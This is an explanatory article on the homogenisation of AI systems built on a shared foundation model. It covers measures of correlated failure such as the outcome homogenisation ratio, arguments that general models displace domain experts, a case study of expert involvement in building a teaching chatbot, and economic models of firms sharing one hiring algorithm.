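# Homogenisation of models built on one shared foundation model, and what happens to domain expertise

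## What homogenisation means and how it is measured

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that its developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for systems such as BERT, which Google uses in its search engine, and GPT-3, which generates text. One such model can underlie a chatbot, a contract checker and a hospital's tool for sorting patient messages, even if the firms that make them are unrelated. Homogenisation means that systems for different applications become more alike because they share methods, data or an underlying model.

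Critics of building many systems on one foundation model worry that developers who start from a general model will overlook what is particular to each field and what its specialists know. They also worry that systems built on the same model will fail on the same cases, so if one system fails a person, the next will too.

### Pre-training and adaptation

Pre-training is the first, general and most expensive stage of making a foundation model. The model is trained on an enormous body of text to do a task that needs no human labelling, such as guessing a missing word in a sentence. The task is useful mainly because a model that gets good at it picks up regularities that help with other work. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a yearly expert review of general-purpose AI, developing a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can afford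 that, and most others build on the models those few produce. The foundation model an application is built on is called its base model, and the application is a derivative of that base model.

Bommasani and colleagues describe this arrangement as the latest stage of a longer convergence. In the 1990s, machine learning let one generic learning algorithm serve many applications, but for language and images, domain experts still had to write the code that turned raw data into useful quantities. From about 2010, deep neural networks learned those quantities directly from pixels or words, and the same network design could serve many fields. With foundation models, the fields came to share the trained model itself. By 2021, almost every leading language system was adapted from one of a handful of models. Specialists had less to do at each stage, which is part of why people tend to raise concerns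 about specialist knowledge and shared failures together.

Adaptation is any way of fitting a base model to a task. Methods differ in how much of the base model they keep, which can be roughly measured by the share of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) left unchanged.

| Form of adaptation | What the developer changes | Base-model weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions and examples in the input | All |
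| Supplying documents | The passages that the model can consult | All |
| Linear probing | A simple new classifier on top of the frozen model | All |
| Partial fine-tuning (the BitFit method) | Only the bias terms, small constants inside each layer | 99.92% |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Potentially none |

The figure for BitFit comes from *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), which used a language model called RoBERTa and left the new classifier out of the count. In the same experiments, full fine-tuning left 0% of the weights unchanged. However, fine-tuning starts from the base model's values, and a weight counts as changed whether it has shifted in the fourth decimal place or been completely overwritten. A fully fine-tuned derivative may therefore behave much like its base model. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the number of shared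 weights is probably the wrong way to think about what two derivatives have in common.

Developers often cannot choose among these methods. When a provider sells access only to a model's outputs, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, customers can adapt the model only through prompts and documents. Anything they build this way contains the whole base model, including its flaws.

### How the definitions differ

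The literature has several names for the risk, and they do not all mean the same thing. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" for a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose everything to one pest. The paper shows mathematically that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall by converging on one algorithm, even when that algorithm is the more accurate choice for each of them alone and no comparable shock occurs. In this model, the harm falls on the decision-makers, such as firms competing to hire.

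*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) focuses on the people being judged. An employer who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces is being arbitrary, but in Creel and Hellman's view does not normally wrong the applicants he rejects. That changes when every employer applies the same rule, because rejected applicants then have nowhere else to go. Different algorithms can also have this effect if they were trained on the same data. Creel and Hellman think exclusion on that scale needs a justification even when the rule is sensible, and an arbitrary rule has none.

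In their 2021 work on foundation models, Bommasani and colleagues use "homogenisation" more loosely. They first define it as the "consolidation of methodologies for building machine learning systems", which is a checkable fact about engineering practice. They then say that all derivatives inherit the defects of their base model, which is a prediction about behaviour. In a later chapter on ethics, they also use the word for the consistent and arbitrary rejection of the same person, citing Creel and Hellman. Consolidation would lead to such rejection only if the prediction is right and the derivatives are used to judge the same people. They present the prediction as settled in the abstract, but in the ethics chapter they call for research on how far shared training data causes uniform failures in derivatives, and allow that developers might remove an unwanted behaviour during adaptation.

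Later definitions mostly broaden what counts as sharing. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues extended monoculture to systems that are merely similar in construction. They also proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that when systems share components, such as training data or a base model, more people will be failed by all of them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) extends the term to decision-makers who use similar datasets or models, and describes the harm as a bottleneck, a narrow place that people must get through to reach many different opportunities. Its example is a résumé-screening service that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use.

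Risk catalogues have since adopted the idea. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), written for people who draft safety standards, has an entry in its chapter on bias titled "Homogenization or correlated failures in model derivatives". It lists the concentration of AI development in a few companies and the similarity of their data as causes. Another entry covers financial firms whose similar models react simultaneously to a market signal, and a third covers critical infrastructure, where one weakness in an underlying model can bring down several components at once. All three describe systems failing together, but the harm falls on a person in the first, a market in the second, and a power grid or chemical plant in the third.

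Harm can also spread between AI systems once they act on people's behalf and deal with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a network in which a few base models are critical nodes because so many agents run on them. Those agents then share failure modes, security holes and biases. Overlap in training data between base models may make this worse, since agents from different companies can also turn out alike. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that if finance or healthcare relies on a few general-purpose models, a fault in one of them becomes a single point of failure. It adds that there is little research on predicting or preventing such failures.

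The usual engineering answer to a single point of failure is defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as layers of independent safeguards, so that when one fails another can still stop the harm. This protection depends on the layers being independent. A company that uses one derivative of a base model to write its code and another derivative of the same model to check it may have fewer than two independent layers.

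A result about ten banks that all run one credit model may not apply to ten banks that each fine-tuned the same base model on their own records. It is even less likely to apply to ten banks whose separate base models were trained on much the same web pages. Similarly, harm to employers does not imply harm to applicants.

### Two claims that can come apart

Two quite different claims are tangled up in all this. Call them A and B.

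Claim A is that domain expertise gets lost or ignored when people build on general models. Domain expertise means what specialists in a field know about its data, categories, exceptions and standards of error, such as which abbreviations in a patient's notes are ambiguous and which mistakes are dangerous rather than merely annoying. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) argues that a model which supposedly works everywhere makes it more tempting to do without the experts. Gipiškis and colleagues list a similar risk, in which people who know little about a field spoil its data by labelling or merging it badly. They list this separately from the risk of models built on one foundation model failing together, and their entry on that risk does not mention experts.

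Claim B is that derivatives fail together, on the same people or cases, more often than systems of separate origin would.

Models can lack domain expertise without making the same errors. Suppose ten hospitals buy diagnostic tools built on ten unrelated base models, and none of the vendors has talked to a radiologist. All ten tools were built without that expertise, but they may well make their mistakes on different patients. Models can also share errors even when experts helped build them. Suppose all ten vendors start from one base model, and each has a team of radiologists choosing the data and checking the outputs. If the base model handles some kind of image badly, and that kind is too rare to turn up in anyone's checks, all ten tools may miss it, however good they are at everything else.

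The claims also need different evidence. Testing A requires comparing general models with specialised ones, or development with experts and development without them. Testing B requires recording which cases each of several systems gets wrong. A study that finds general models more accurate than specialist ones counts against one version of A but does not bear on B. The claims could be linked, because an expert who inspects a derivative might catch a flaw inherited from its base model, so neglecting experts could make shared failures more likely. That link would need evidence, since it does not follow from the definitions.

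### The outcome homogenisation ratio

B is the easier of the two to put a number on. Bommasani and colleagues proposed the measure in 2022. They imagine a set of people, each of whom meets every one of several systems, and they call it a systemic failure when all of those systems fail the same person. Less accurate systems will produce more systemic failures by sheer bad luck, so the raw count is not much use. They therefore divide it by what luck would predict:

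**H = (share of cases that all the systems fail) ÷ (product of the systems' separate failure rates)**

H is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems' failures were independent. An H of 0 means that no one is failed by every system, an H of 1 means that these systemic failures are exactly as common as independence predicts, and an H above 1 means that there is outcome homogenisation. The systems can do different jobs, such as assessing loans and assessing insurance claims, as long as the same people pass through all of them.

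If three systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, all three will fail the same person in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or 0.1%. If all three actually fail the same 1% of people, then H = 0.01 ÷ 0.001 = 10, meaning systemic failure is ten times as common as it would be if the failures were independent.

Accuracy cannot show this because it is measured for one system at a time. Here are three ways those systems' failures could be distributed across 1,000 people. The counts in the middle row are one of many patterns that give an H of 10.

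| Pattern | No system fails them | One does | Two do | All three do | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 729 | 243 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| Some overlap | 747 | 216 | 27 | 10 | 10 |
| Complete overlap | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In every row, each system fails exactly 100 of the 1,000 people. An auditor who tested the systems one by one would find each of them 90% accurate and could not tell which row they came from. Similarly, in the first experiments with H, sets of systems with nearly identical error rates differed considerably in the number of people whom every system failed.

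The table also shows that homogenisation, in this sense, adds no errors. Each row has 300 failures, but they are spread differently, and the number of people who suffer any failure drops from 271 to 100. Whether that is worse depends on the stakes. It hardly matters for song recommendations, but while being refused by one lender out of three is a nuisance, being refused by all three can prevent someone from buying a house. Overlapping failures also make second opinions less useful. If a clinic followed the majority verdict of the three systems, it would be wrong about 28 people in the first row and 100 in the last.

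The ratio H has a ceiling, because the share of cases that all the systems fail cannot be larger than the failure rate of the best system. With three systems that each fail 10% of people, H can reach 100, but with three that each fail half, it cannot go above 4. An H of 3 may therefore be close to total overlap, and it is risky to compare H between sets of systems with very different failure rates. H is also sensitive to small changes in the number of failures. In the example above, we would expect one systemic failure per 1,000 people by chance, so one more would double H. Bommasani and colleagues warn that trends in systemic failures can be unstable even in tightly controlled settings.

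When researchers have no record of the same individuals passing through every system, they can compute H for groups instead. They multiply the systems' failure rates within each group, average the results over the groups, and divide by the same denominator as before. Suppose the population is split evenly into two groups, and each of the three systems fails one group 15% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is still 10%, and the group version of H is 1.75. This version misses people whom every system fails for reasons unrelated to their group, so it can be near 1 while the individual version is high.

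Measuring homogenisation also requires deciding what counts as a failure. An error such as a misread scan is a fairly clear case, since no scan has to be misread. Rejection is harder to classify. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without one but not how many people do. They imagine 100 candidates and 90 firms that hire one person each. Ten people end up jobless whether the firms use one ranking or ninety. Each firm passes over 99 of the 100 candidates either way, so if "not hired" is the failure, H is about 0.25 in both cases and does not detect the monoculture. H could detect it if the failure were "not interviewed", because several firms can interview the same person, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who never gets the job.

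The main difficulty with H is its denominator, which assumes that unrelated systems fail independently. Independence is a null model, meaning an assumption about how often unrelated systems would agree, against which a researcher measures any excess. It is a strict assumption, because unrelated systems can fail together simply when a case is hard. Suppose that one case in ten is a blurred scan that any system gets wrong 55% of the time, and that the error rate on clear scans is 5%. Three systems with nothing in common, including training data, would each fail on 10% of cases overall. All three would fail together on about 1.7% of cases, compared with the 0.1% that independence predicts, so H would be nearly 17, higher than in the worked example. Human judges can produce the same pattern when they have the same prejudices or are all looking for the same kind of employee, as Bommasani and colleagues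 acknowledge. A high H shows that failures are concentrated in certain cases. To show that a common base model is the reason, a researcher needs to test a second set of systems, built without that base model, on the same cases.

Error correlation is the tendency of two models to be wrong on the same items or to give the same wrong answer. The second is more specific, since hard questions alone can make two models err together. If two models both get a four-option multiple-choice question wrong and pick blindly among the three wrong options, they will match a third of the time. In practice, some wrong options are more plausible than others, so the proper baseline is usually higher than a third, and researchers have to choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different providers chose identical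 wrong answers more often than a baseline calculated for each pair would predict. A buyer who takes one model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

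## The conceptual argument that general models displace domain experts

Nic Fishman (University of Oxford) and Leif Hancox-Li (the bank Capital One) make the main case for claim A in *Should attention be all we need?*. The paper is about the transformer, a network design that engineers invented for machine translation and later applied to images, speech and protein folding. Models that share only a design have less in common than models built on the same trained model. For example, two hospitals could each train a transformer from scratch on their own scans, and the resulting models would share no weights. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a transformer but not a foundation model, because its makers trained it only for that task.

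Most of the argument still applies to foundation models, and part of it gets stronger. A team that borrows only a design has to collect training data from the field and will probably meet some specialists while doing so, whereas a team that borrows a trained model may need only a prompt. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) cite the paper for the separate worry about shared failures (claim B).

Fishman and Hancox-Li grant that sharing has benefits. Researchers in computer vision can now read papers on language and borrow techniques from them without the special training this used to take. A common tool also lets people from different fields work together without first agreeing on everything. Fields with little data of their own may gain the most. Bommasani and colleagues, in their 2021 work on foundation models, mention healthcare, law, and languages with too few texts to train a model from scratch.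 The question is whether fields also lose something they could have kept.

### From portable code to missing experts

The argument starts from the "Portability Trap", which *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes as the failure to see that a tool designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers learn early that good code is reusable. Machine learning encourages this habit because it sorts problems by their form. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether an applicant will be a bad employee are all the same kind of classification problem, so the same software seems to suit all three.

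The mistakes have different consequences, though. A résumé screener that wrongly rejects someone ends that person's application, while one that wrongly lets someone through makes a little extra work for the employer. A court's risk tool that wrongly labels a defendant as dangerous can keep them locked up. People who stay within one field can also fall into the trap, since two courts in different places may have different concerns about fairness.

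Selbst and colleagues, writing about tools for making algorithms fair, criticise transfer learning, in which a model trained on one task is reused for another. Transfer learning treats a new setting as a change in the statistics of the data, which they think is too crude to capture how social settings differ. The criticism also applies to foundation models, because pre-training followed by adaptation is a form of transfer learning. It has less force against models that take written instructions, because a developer can now describe a court's rules and priorities in plain words, although someone still has to know what those rules and priorities are.

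Fishman and Hancox-Li extend the argument to domain experts, who can tell a developer which data to use, how to turn it into useful quantities, and how to notice when an output is wrong. If a model supposedly works in every field, developers will be more tempted to skip those conversations, to save money or for other reasons. An engineer who can plug a vision model into a language task has less reason to consult a linguist, and so may never learn what sociolinguists know about the harm that language systems can do.

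This is a guess about incentives. They cite well-known machine learning failures as examples of the trap, but they give no figures on whether teams consult experts less once they have a general model. The history of data collection offers some support. According to Bommasani and colleagues, making a labelled dataset usually meant working with domain experts and learning about the data's flaws. Foundation models need so much data that some researchers began to prioritise quantity. One team gathered 30 million image-text pairs and chose to leave in watermarks and white borders, even though these affected the model's quality.

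Experts may also find it harder to challenge a model. When people designed the inputs by hand, a doctor could look at the list and say that one was meaningless, but a network that learns its own features provides no such list. Fishman and Hancox-Li treat this growing opacity as a separate risk and acknowledge that better methods of explaining models might reduce it.

They also use "expert" more broadly than most people do, and say it is reasonable to treat members of any group a system could harm as experts on that system's decisions. A benefits claimant knows things about the benefits system that its administrators don't. Such people were rarely consulted to begin with, and a process that stops consulting specialists will leave them out too. The argument draws on feminist philosophers of science, who hold that every account of the world comes from some standpoint and that several standpoints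 are better than one. When fewer models are in use, fewer standpoints shape the decisions.

One reply is that "homogenization is not inevitable", as Bommasani and colleagues write, because developers can restore missing standpoints by widening the range of perspectives in their data and having a model answer in the voices of different kinds of people. This would help with some of the problem. For example, they cite research suggesting that BERT's built-in measure of similarity is Anglocentric, and broader data might correct that. But they were discussing diversity of perspective, and a model that can write in a nurse's voice may still lack a nurse's knowledge.

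### Path dependency and the loss of cross-checks

A developer who wanted to use another method, perhaps one that a field's specialists trust more, would have worse tools, fewer colleagues and less chance of a publishable result. Developers and researchers have spent years building software for neural networks, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and learning how to get good results from these networks. Fishman and Hancox-Li call this path dependency, meaning that earlier choices make it hard to switch, even if those choices were partly accidents. Each further investment in the leading method makes the next one easier, so its advantage over other methods grows.

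Some evidence suggests that the leading method need not be the best. In metric learning, which trains models to tell how similar two things are, a decade of apparent progress nearly vanished once researchers accounted for the extra computing power that newer methods had used. In image recognition, an older design called a convolutional network became competitive with transformers once engineers gave it some of the same refinements. This second case shows that the field had underrated convolutional networks, but also that researchers could revive them, using tools that already existed for neural networks. Finding out what less closely related approaches could do would require a similar investment, which hardly anyone has a reason to make.

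Losing alternative methods is a particular problem for scientists, who often test a result by reaching it in several different ways, which is called triangulation. Suppose two methods for answering yes-or-no questions are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of each other. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 90% of the time, so checking one against the other adds nothing. Triangulation works even for a scientist who doesn't know which method to trust, but the alternatives have to be good enough to be worth using.

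One possible reply comes from Hedden and Raghavan, who argue that a single hiring system combining several algorithms can do at least as well as a market in which each firm uses its own, and often better. They are unsure whether anyone could build such a system in practice. It would also need different algorithms to combine, and path dependency is a reason to expect fewer of them.

Fishman and Hancox-Li also argue for keeping many methods in use because diverse groups can beat groups of the most able. This argument comes from simulations by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, and is weaker than it sounds. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reran the simulations and then changed the problem. In the original version, 2,000 possible answers lie around a loop, each with a random score from 1 to 100. Every searcher has three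 step lengths, each between 1 and 12, and moves whenever one of its steps leads to a better answer. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. Nine searchers picked at random reached an average score of 94.82, against 92.53 for the nine that did best alone, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

On a random loop, however, the best searchers are just those whose step lengths happen to suit that loop, and those lengths are no help on the next one. Grim and colleagues therefore made the loops smoother, so that neighbouring answers had similar scores and a searcher who did well on one loop tended to do well on others. Past a certain smoothness, the most able group won narrowly (0.760 to 0.756 at one setting). But when they raised the maximum step length from 12 to 24, the random group won again at a smoothness where the able group had been winning. The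 able searchers used similar steps, while a random group covered more of the possibilities.

So diversity matters more under some conditions and ability under others. Fishman and Hancox-Li accept that true experts can do much better than a diverse group of non-experts, and say that this counts against general tools because they push experts out. That is a fair point. But Grim and colleagues define an expert as someone whose skill carries over to new problems of the same type, and a supporter of general models could argue that a good model meets this definition. Head-to-head tests are needed to find out whether it does in a given field.

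### The argument as premises

The steps fit together roughly as follows. The first five premises are empirical, and the last is a moral claim.

| | Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reliable system for a field needs knowledge that its specialists have. | Build systems with and without specialists, and compare them on cases that other specialists choose. |
| 2 | Developers who start from a general model consult specialists less. | Compare project records from similar teams that did and did not start from one. |
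| 3 | The general model does not already contain the missing knowledge. | Test unadapted models on the distinctions and exceptions that specialists care about. |
| 4 | Developers cannot easily add that knowledge afterwards. | Add the same material at different stages of training and compare the results. |
| 5 | Switching costs stop developers from moving to methods that would serve the field better. | Give a neglected method comparable money, time and computing power. |
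| 6 | People have a claim to be heard about systems that could harm them, even if the systems are accurate. | No experiment could settle this. |

**Conclusion:** building on general models tends to produce systems that serve specialised fields worse, and that ignore people who ought to have a say.

Part of this argument can fail without the rest failing. If general models contain most of what specialists know, the claim that they perform worse is much weaker, but the moral complaint still holds. If developers consult specialists as much as before, the moral complaint is weaker, but the systems may still be poor because the specialists' advice has no effect on the model.

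### A social route and a technical route

The premises allow for two ways expertise could be lost. The first is social, where nobody asks the experts. The second is technical, where the model's weights lack what the experts know and that knowledge is hard to add, however many experts a developer hires. The two problems need different remedies. A rule that hospitals must consult radiologists would deal with the social problem but might do nothing about the technical one. Better pre-training data might help the model in radiology without leading hospitals to consult radiologists.

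Fishman and Hancox-Li mostly describe the social route. Mundt, Ovalle and colleagues (2025) explain the technical one clearly in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, where they compare training a model to baking. A baker can decorate a finished cake but can't stir in another egg. Similarly, they argue, changes to a model after training are either superficial or come with serious trade-offs, and adding something really new may damage what is already there. Anyone who wants a different model has to train again, at great expense.

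They support this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that training a model on human ratings mainly changes its style and leaves its abilities much as they were. The hypothesis covers only one method of adaptation, and fine-tuning on ten thousand pathology reports could have a different result. Their other example is ChatGPT, which between the spring and June of 2023 got worse at identifying prime numbers, presumably while its maker was trying to improve it. This does illustrate a trade-off, but it fits poorly with the cake analogy, because an update that can ruin an ability changes more than style. Developers can also supply documents instead of changing the model. The analogy is a hypothesis about training, and experiments on adding knowledge late can test it.

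Some expert knowledge is hard to get into a model simply because nobody has written it down. The best example comes from an account of one team that tried to collect such knowledge.

### Whether experts come back in later

The most natural objection to the argument is that experts still take part, only at a later stage. They may no longer design a model's inputs, but they can help to adapt it, write examples for it and judge its answers. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) describes experts choosing measures of success that suit their field and, in healthcare, finding subtle failures that automatic scores miss. This shows what experts could do, but not how much they do in practice or whether anyone acts on their work.

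*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed record of a three-person team at a private American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. A researcher spent 12 weeks inside the team between June and August 2025. The domain experts were consultants who already gave such advice in person.

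The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but gave up because recording would have changed the conversations and damaged the trust they relied on. Lecturers sometimes come to a consultant with problems that could hurt their careers. Few of those conversations will appear on the public web pages used to train models. The team next staged consultations with four volunteers, but the material was messy and there was too little of it. They then built a simulated lecturer that sent questions by text and paid 18 experts to answer them, which produced just over 130 dialogues.

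The team judged that 130 dialogues were useful for evaluation but too few and too similar for fine-tuning. They expanded the dataset to 1,000 with synthetic dialogues modelled on the originals, but ran out of time to check these before training. Most of the chatbot's training data therefore imitated expert advice but had not been reviewed by an expert.

Evaluation followed much the same pattern. The developers drafted criteria from guidance they found online, decided that these were too generic, and held three 90-minute workshops in which experts revised them. A second language model would then apply the criteria to the chatbot's answers. The experts noticed that its scores differed from their own, but they couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores, so they mostly made small edits. Rating whole conversations proved too tedious for the experts, so the developers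 took over, feeling that they had learned by then how an expert would judge. They also considered dropping any criterion on which most answers got perfect scores, since it did not help to tell two models apart. A specialist might still want to keep a test that every model passes, in case a later one fails it.

The experts had some influence over design as well as scoring. A scholar of teaching from the university's teaching centre set the project's goals and requirements. The developers also used weak scores to decide what to fix, so the scoring criteria had some effect on the chatbot. The other experts mainly supplied raw material and standards, and had little control over how the team used them. One of them joked uneasily about handing over "all my tips and tricks".

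The case fits claim A, though not quite for the reason Fishman and Hancox-Li give. They expected developers to feel that a general model made experts unnecessary, but these developers said openly that they were not experts and needed help. Cost, tedium and a shortage of time limited the experts' role, and the developers could carry on without them because a model made it easy to generate text. Szymanski and colleagues followed only one team at one institution, with no comparison group. A team building the same tool without a foundation model might have given its experts no larger a role.

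The chatbot was also adapted for a single field. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that experts who want to influence a general model face a harder task. They reviewed the ways outsiders contribute to such models and assessed how much power each gives them, on a scale from being consulted, through being included in discussions and collaborating, to ownership.

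Most methods scored near the bottom. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. The raters are usually crowd workers or contractors, and the developer decides what counts as better. Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a model and suggest their own, then kept those with broad agreement. In September 2023 OpenAI invited outside specialists to join a network of "red teamers", who try to make a model misbehave. Red teaming draws on expertise and can involve weeks of use and discussion, but the company still decides what to do about the findings.

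Suresh and colleagues conclude that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far any community can shape a model meant for everyone. One cause is that companies have little reason to share control. The other is that people know most about concrete situations, and a general model isn't built for any particular one. This second cause would remain even if a university or a government owned the model. A schoolteacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom, but has no special insight into whether a model should above all be respectful or convey clear intentions.

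The review's scale measures specialists' power, not their knowledge. A toxicologist who spends a month testing a model and has no vote on its release may still teach its makers a great deal. Scoring also becomes partly a form of design when a developer trains a model on the scores, because whoever sets the standard then affects how the model behaves. The review leaves out the general use of human-made training data, so it does not settle how much influence specialists have when a company hires them to write examples for a general model. Counting the specialists wouldn't settle it either, since a thousand doctors might write test questions without changing anything except a published score. Better evidence would be a record of the data, categories or release decisions that a developer changed because specialists objected.

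### Giving each field its own layer

If the ceiling on participation exists because foundation models are general, participation could move to a layer built for a specific field. Suresh and colleagues propose such a layer, which they call a "subfloor", between the foundation model and the finished applications. Bodies such as charities, unions or local governments would run it, and it would hold what a whole field can share, such as datasets, fine-tuned models, audits and rules for use. Individual hospitals or newspapers would then build on the subfloor or decide not to use a model at all.

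The main example is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the notes. It has to work for many accents and dialects, and a single clinic won't have enough recordings to test whether it does. Patient organisations could pool recordings from their communities, use them to fine-tune one speech model, and identify the risks that most need auditing, such as those in Black maternal health. Each clinic would then test the software on its own patients. In finance, where banks prefer to evaluate their fraud detectors in private, the shared layer might consist of spot checks, a public hotline for wrongly declined payments, and working groups attached to the industry's existing security council.

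These cases are hypothetical, although the researchers discussed each with someone from the field. The proposal also has problems, which they acknowledge. It relies on unpaid work from people who may have little time. It could make it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. A subfloor with a very large remit might become as remote as the companies it was supposed to balance. The proposal also depends on adaptation working well.

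A further difficulty concerns claim B. Pooled recordings and shared audits should make errors rarer, but a patient whose way of speaking is missing from those recordings could be misheard at every clinic that builds on the shared speech model.

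## Mathematical models of many decision-makers sharing one algorithm

A speech model that every clinic shares may get fewer patients' words wrong than the clinics' separate systems would. Each clinic then has a good reason to use it, but the clinics or their patients might do better if some clinics used other systems. Economists and computer scientists have studied this possibility with mathematical models, mostly of hiring by firms.

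Shared errors are most obviously harmful when a mistake costs more if everyone makes it at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) has a formula for this. Two models recommend doses to a very large number of farms, and one has a slightly higher expected error (r₂) than the other (r₁). The errors of farms that use the same model have a correlation of ρ. Each farm's own error has a weight of 1, and the error in the farms' average dose has an extra weight of λ. Moving some farms to the less accurate model is then an improvement if

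**λ > (r₂ − r₁) ÷ (2ρr₁)**

Suppose the worse model's error is 10% higher and ρ is 0.5. Some farms should then use the worse model if the average error has more than a tenth of the weight given to individual errors. If ρ is 0, mistakes cancel out across farms and every farm should use the better model.

### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model needs no extra penalty for collective error. Two firms have one job each to fill, and hiring goes like this:

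1. Each candidate has a true value, which neither firm can see.
2. Each firm decides whether to rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. Both methods make random errors. The human evaluators err independently of each other. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it they get exactly the same list.
3. A random draw decides which firm goes first. That firm hires the top candidate on its list.
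4. The other firm hires the highest candidate on its own list who is still available.

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure welfare by the total value of the people hired.

In an example with invented numbers, one of three candidates, A, is worth 1 to a firm and the other two are worth 0.

| Probability that A is ranked | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the algorithm | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
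| By a human evaluator | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

If both firms use human evaluators, the firm that goes first hires A with probability 0.55. If it misses A, it has hired one of the poor candidates, and the second firm hires A if its evaluator ranks A above the other. That evaluator ranks A first with probability 0.55 and second with probability 0.30. When A is second, half the time the candidate ranked above A is the one already hired, so the second firm hires A with probability 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70. The probability that one of the firms hires A is therefore 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.865.

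If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires A whenever A is in the top two places on the shared list, which has a probability of 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. This is lower, even though the algorithm is better than a human at picking A. When the shared list puts A last, neither firm hires A, because there is no second ranking that might place A higher.

Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does:

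| A firm's chance of hiring A | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the algorithm | 0.463 | 0.425 |
| It uses a human | 0.4325 | 0.415 |

So both firms adopt the algorithm and have a 0.425 chance each, when they would have had 0.4325 each if both had kept their humans. The total would be highest, at about 0.878, if one firm used the algorithm and the other used a human, but the firm with the human would then gain by switching. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

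Their general theorem relies on two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is worth more on average than the second. A firm that hires second therefore does better with an independent ranking than with the one its rival used. The second condition is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival's ranking was less accurate, because the rival is more likely to have passed over a good candidate. When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though both would do better if both used humans.

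The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm would rather use a human, because the human's judgement is independent of the algorithm's. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, each does only as well as it would with a human against a rival using the algorithm. That is worse than each would do if both used humans. With a very slight further improvement, both firms strictly prefer the algorithm, even though they would still be better off if both used humans.

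The harm therefore occurs only within a certain range of accuracy. If the algorithm is barely better than a human, one firm may use it while the other doesn't. If it is much better, both firms use it and both gain. In the example, the paradox disappears once the algorithm puts A last less than 13.5% of the time, since that is how often two independent humans both miss A.

### How much the firms can lose

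Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples show small losses. In one, with three candidates, the firms end up about 4% worse off than if both had used humans. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under Plackett–Luce, a common model of ranking errors, sharing a list makes no difference. With 15 candidates and another type of error, a firm can do better by using the same list as its rival. The result depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings, which an employer is unlikely to know.

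Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that the price of anarchy is never more than 2, for any number of firms and any number of shared or private rankings. (Jon Kleinberg, who co-developed the 2021 model, is a different person.) The price of anarchy is the best total the firms could achieve, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, meaning the worst situation in which no firm can gain by changing its own choice. In the example above, it is 0.878 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.03.

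The proof compares the equilibrium with the best arrangement. In equilibrium, some of the people a firm would have hired under the best arrangement have already gone to firms that chose earlier. If those people account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the equilibrium is worth at least half as much as the best arrangement, because they all have jobs. If they account for less than half, most of the value was still available to firms that switched to the rankings they would have used in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms' current hires must be worth at least that much.

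This reassuring result depends on two assumptions. The first is that no hire has negative value. When Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for employees who cost more than they produce, a shared algorithm can turn an overall gain into a loss. The second is that a ranking is always at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A ranking that is biased against some group can violate this assumption. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the guarantee weakens from a factor of 2 to a factor of 5, and with no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

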